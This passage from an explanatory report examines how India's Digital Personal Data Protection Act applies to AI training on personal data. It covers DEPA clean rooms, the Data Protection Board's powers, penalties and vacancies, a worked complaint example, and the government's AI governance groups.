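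This would help the bank prove who consented and identify the 20,000 conversations to remove. It would not make a vague purpose specific or remove anything from a trained model.

The Guidelines raise dynamic notices only as a question. The bank could show one when a customer opens a chat, asking whether it may also use that conversation for training, and ask again if the purpose changes. This would work better for future conversations than for the million the bank already holds. Customers who see such questions constantly may agree without reading them.

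The committee suggested a possible new right to data portability, which would let people move their data from one company to another. The Guidelines also recommend portability standards to increase the supply of data for AI. The Act does not include this right. Section 11 entitles people only to a summary of their data and information on who has received it. Consent managers will offer something close to portability between companies that join their platforms. In the Rules' illustration, a customer uses the platform to tell one bank to send her statement to another. But moving her data to a new company does not remove it from the first company's model.

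### DEPA for AI Training

The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) began in finance as a system for sharing people's data with their consent. DEPA for AI Training adapts it so that developers can train models on data held by banks, hospitals and other institutions without receiving a copy. MeitY launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training in Bengaluru on 31 October 2026, with support from iSPIRT, according to Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). iSPIRT describes the handbook as a draft for discussion.

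The scheme would work roughly as follows if several banks wanted to train a model together:

1. Each bank describes its dataset. The banks and the developer sign an electronic contract that sets out which data the developer may use, for what purpose and on what conditions. Software enforces these terms.
2. The developer brings its model to a confidential clean room. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* defines this as an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically that nobody has tampered with it.
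3. The model trains on the data inside the clean room, and the developer never receives the raw conversations. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result, usually by adding random noise during training. The parties set a "privacy budget", which caps how much the training may reveal about individuals.
4. The system records the contracts, the proof of the clean room's integrity and the privacy budget used, so that auditors can check them later.

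The main practical benefit of DEPA is that institutions don't have to negotiate every project separately. iSPIRT cites a study of brain tumours in which 71 institutions spent years on legal agreements and technical integration. Its demonstrations of DEPA include a similar medical task and one closer to the banks' interests, predicting which borrowers will default.

Each bank using DEPA still needs its customers' consent or another ground under the Act, because training in a clean room is processing even though the conversations never leave the bank's control. iSPIRT accepts that consent remains necessary where the law requires it. The contract in the first step is between institutions, so customers do not sign it. Critics say the handbook benefits institutions and model builders and overlooks the people whose data is used. iSPIRT replies that it provides for "data collaboratives", through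 which individuals could bargain as a group over how developers use their data and what they get in return.

Differential privacy could make withdrawal of consent easier to handle, because a model that depends very little on any one customer's data would need little change when that customer withdraws. However, the noise it adds can make the model worse, and the Guidelines warn that privacy-enhancing technologies can reduce performance on some benchmarks. They also caution that DEPA has only a limited role in governing what a model does after training. For example, a chatbot trained in a clean room that protects customers' conversations could still give customers bad advice. The committee therefore wanted these trade-offs examined before anyone adopts the scheme, and called for bias audits, transparency requirements and rules for sensitive sectors alongside it.

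## Who enforces the Act, and who is meant to close its gaps?

The Data Protection Board of India will enforce the Act. In early December 2026, it had no known chairperson or members, and most of its powers do not start until 13 May 2027. The government has set up a group of ministers and officials to study gaps in AI law, but the Board is not a member.

### How the Board works

The central government decides how many members the Board has and appoints all of them, including the chairperson (section 19, India Code). At least one must be an expert in law. Members serve for two years, and the government may reappoint them.

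The Board cannot start an inquiry on its own. Under section 27(1), it could inquire into an AI developer after a complaint by a data principal, a reference from the central or a state government, a court's direction, or the developer's own report of a data breach. A newspaper investigation showing that a company trained a model on private photographs would not be enough to start an inquiry, and a campaign group could not complain on other people's behalf without involving one of them. This seriously limits the Board's oversight of AI training, because people seldom know that a company has used their data.

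If the Board finds sufficient grounds to proceed, it can summon witnesses, demand documents and inspect data, presumably including training datasets. It cannot take away equipment if that could disrupt a company's daily work, so it probably could not seize the servers that run a model.

The Board can issue interim orders and binding directions, send the parties to mediation, or accept a voluntary undertaking. An undertaking is a company's promise to do or stop doing something, and it ends the proceedings on that matter unless the company breaks it. The power to issue directions is broad enough that the Board might use it to make a company delete training data or withdraw a model, although the Act mentions neither. Once the Board has penalised a fiduciary at least twice, it can also advise the government to block public access to the fiduciary's service.

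The Board may impose a penalty only for a significant breach. The Schedule to the Act sets these maximums (a crore is 10 million):

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security safeguards | Rs 250 crore |
| Failing to report a data breach | Rs 200 crore |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | Rs 200 crore |
| Breaking the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | Rs 150 crore |
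| Any other breach, including processing without consent | Rs 50 crore |
| Breach of a data principal's own duties, such as by making a frivolous complaint | Rs 10,000 |

Training on personal data without consent falls under one of the Act's lower penalty limits. The limit does not rise with a company's turnover, so a large developer might find the penalty cheaper than retraining its model. It is unclear whether training once on a million people's data counts as one breach or many. The government can raise the limits by notification, but only to twice their original level.

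Anyone aggrieved by the Board's order has 60 days to appeal to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal, which should try to decide within six months. The Tribunal's decision can be appealed to the Supreme Court.

### What Annexure 3 gets wrong

Annexure 3 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* says the Board can investigate "harms caused by misuse of AI-driven profiling". Profiling means using data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan. The Act does not mention profiling or AI, and it lets the Board investigate breaches of duty rather than harms themselves.

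Suppose a lender's model rates Meera, the company director from the earlier examples, as a bad risk. The Board could investigate if the lender had no legal ground for using her data. It could also do so if the data were wrong, because section 8(3) requires a fiduciary to ensure that data likely to be used in a decision about someone are complete, accurate and consistent. But if Meera had consented and the data were correct, the Board would probably have nothing to investigate, even if the model gave everyone in her neighbourhood a lower score. The main exception is a lender that the government has designated as a significant data fiduciary, which must check its algorithmic software for risks to people's rights. The Act gives Meera no right to an explanation or a human decision.

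The annexure's description is more accurate for children. Section 9 prohibits tracking them, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertising at them, subject to exemptions. It also prohibits processing likely to have a detrimental effect on a child's well-being, so here the Board can consider harm directly.

Annexure 4 of the Guidelines matches AI harms to laws. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, it lists laws on disability, transgender persons, wages and caste atrocities, but not the Digital Personal Data Protection Act.

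Annexure 3 also describes the Act as requiring safeguards against the misuse of sensitive data. The Act does require security safeguards, but they apply to all personal data, and it has no separate category of sensitive data. The same rules apply to a medical record and a delivery address, except that the government considers sensitivity as one factor when it designates significant data fiduciaries, and the Board must consider the type of data when it sets a penalty.

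India currently has such a category. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act lets people claim compensation from a company whose negligent security for sensitive personal data, such as health or financial details, causes wrongful loss or gain. The annexure's description will become less accurate when the Digital Personal Data Protection Act repeals that section on 13 May 2027.

### A Board with no members

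On 6 May 2026, MeitY invited applications within 30 days for the Data Protection Board's chairperson and four members, according to Hindustan Times. It had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, and none were known as of early December.

Consent manager registration opened even though the Board has no members. On 14 November the ministry announced that its secretary, S. Krishnan, had launched an online portal for applications, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). Indian companies with a net worth of at least Rs 2 crore may apply, and the Board will assess the applications and publish a list of those it registers. It cannot do this without members. Section 23(2) prevents challenges to the Board's decisions merely because a seat is vacant, but it does not allow the Board to act when every seat is vacant. There is also no chairperson to delegate the work to officers.

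The vacancies have not yet delayed complaints about AI training, because the Board cannot hear such complaints until May 2027. If the government appoints members early in 2027, the Board could still be ready by then, although it would also have to hire staff.

The delay already affects people who go to court. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, says the Board exists in law but not in fact, and notes that courts increasingly refer litigants to it. Section 39, in force since November 2025, bars civil courts from hearing any matter "for which the Board is empowered". The Board does not yet have the power to hear complaints against data fiduciaries, so the better reading is that the bar does not yet cover those complaints. If a court read the bar more broadly, litigants would have nowhere to take them until May 2027.

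### Whether the Board is independent

Critics doubt that the Data Protection Board will be independent of the government. In *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, Siddiqui (2026) thinks the Act will not secure the Board's independence, although people commonly believe that a law creating a regulator does so.

Several provisions of the Act raise concerns about the Board's independence from the government. Members serve two-year terms, so a member who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy the government. The Board needs the government's approval to appoint staff, and from May 2027 it must supply any information the government requests for the purposes of the Act. The Board will also have to rule on complaints against government bodies, since the Act applies to the State as well as to companies.

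The government has a financial interest in AI too. According to the Guidelines, the government's IndiaAI Mission is supporting four startups that are building foundation models, and 60% of that support is in equity. The Board may therefore have to investigate companies in which the government holds a stake.

The Act, which the government drafted, includes provisions meant to protect the Data Protection Board's independence. Section 28(1) requires the Board to function as "an independent body". The government cannot reduce members' pay after appointing them or remove them without a hearing, and the Act lists the grounds for disqualification. The Board must give reasons for closing a case, and a separate tribunal hears appeals.

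These protections are useful but do not fully answer the criticism. The government that wants to remove a member also hears that member's case, and pay protection does not help a member who hopes for reappointment. A longer, non-renewable term would address the reappointment problem more directly.

### One complaint at two dates

Suppose Meera learns in December 2026 that her messaging app has trained a chatbot on her private messages. The public-data exclusion does not apply, because she never made the messages public. Her legal position depends on when she complains.

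| | December 2026 | After 13 May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company need consent or a legitimate use? | No | Yes |
| Can she ask for a summary of her data, or for erasure? | Not under the Act | Yes |
| Must the company answer her grievance? | Not under the Act | Yes |
| Can the Board inquire? | No | Yes, after she has used the company's grievance procedure |
| Maximum penalty for training without consent | None | Rs 50 crore |
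| Can she claim compensation? | Possibly, under section 43A of the Information Technology Act | Not under the Act |

In December 2026 she has to rely on other laws. If the company advertised her messages as private, she could complain about a misleading advertisement under the Consumer Protection Act. A claim under section 43A would be difficult. Her messages would have to contain sensitive data, and the company could argue that it trained the chatbot deliberately and that its security never failed.

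If she complains again in June 2027, the Board cannot penalise the company for lacking consent in December 2026, because the Act did not yet require consent. But the Board can examine any later training and ask on what ground the company still keeps her messages for training.

Meera's complaint would then go through these steps:

1. She asks the company for a summary of her data and how it processes them. This should reveal whether it uses her messages for training.
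2. She files a grievance with the company. She must do this before she can go to the Board.
3. If the reply does not satisfy her, she complains to the Board online. The Board decides whether there are sufficient grounds for an inquiry.
4. If the company relies on consent, it must prove that it gave her notice and that she agreed. Her consent to the delivery of messages would not cover training a chatbot.
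5. The Board can direct the company to stop and to erase her messages from its training data. If the breach is significant, it can also impose a penalty.

The penalty would go to the government. Meera would receive money only if the company agreed to pay her, for instance in mediation. By June 2027 she would have more rights against the company but would have lost her possible claim to compensation under section 43A.

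Her case would be stronger if the chatbot repeated her messages to strangers. That could be a data breach, which the company would have to report to her and to the Board. If poor safeguards caused it, the maximum penalty would rise to Rs 250 crore.

### The group that reviews the gaps

The Board could clarify the Act only gradually, by deciding complaints like Meera's. The Act does not expressly allow it to make general rules; the central government has that power. For three years from the Act's commencement, the government can also issue orders to remove difficulties in applying it, provided the orders are consistent with the Act. Parliament would have to make any larger change.

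The Guidelines propose that an AI Governance Group review the open issues on data protection. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair this small, permanent group of government departments, advisory bodies and regulators, including the Data Protection Board, the competition authority and the Reserve Bank of India. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. In the short term, the government would carry out a regulatory gap analysis, suggest legal amendments and publish a master circular listing the laws that apply to AI. The Guidelines set no deadline for any of this.

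MeitY created a modified version of the group on 13 April 2026 through an office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). Vikaspedia, a government information portal, says this formally put the Guidelines' recommendation into effect. However, the IT minister chairs the group instead of the Principal Scientific Adviser, who is an ordinary member. The other members include the junior IT minister, the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog and the secretaries of several departments. Neither the Data Protection Board nor any other regulator is a member.

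Leaving out the Board made little difference in April, when it had nobody to send. It will matter more once complaints begin, because the Board will see where the Act is unclear in practice. The group can still consult the Board, since the group's tasks include coordinating policy with regulators.

The group must also study regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments, as the committee proposed, but its terms of reference do not mention data protection. MeitY added several economic tasks, such as assessing how AI will affect jobs and sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The group will have to divide its attention between these tasks and the open issues on data protection.

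MeitY has also set up an expert committee to brief the group and provide expertise, according to its *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*. The MeitY secretary chairs the committee, and its members include professors from two Indian Institutes of Technology and industry representatives (IANS, 2026). Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India’s AI Governance Framework* lists identifying regulatory gaps among the committee's tasks. However, the committee only advises, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), so it cannot resolve the gaps it finds.

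As of early December 2026, neither body is known to have published a gap analysis or the master circular. The ministry could use a circular to tell developers how it interprets the public-data exclusion or the research exemption, but the circular could not change the Act, and a court could disagree with the ministry's interpretation.

### The delayed paper on AI regulation

The government has moved away from the committee's view that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, which combines regulation with technical measures. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes'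 *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also expected consultations on legislation within weeks.

The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December. MeitY explained the delay by citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

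The topics the minister announced did not include data protection. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) mentions safety, deepfakes and skills, and Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* adds psychological risks and inclusive development. The consultation paper could still cover training on personal data, since the minister gave only an outline. If it does not, a new AI law could leave the questions about consent, public data and research to the Act.
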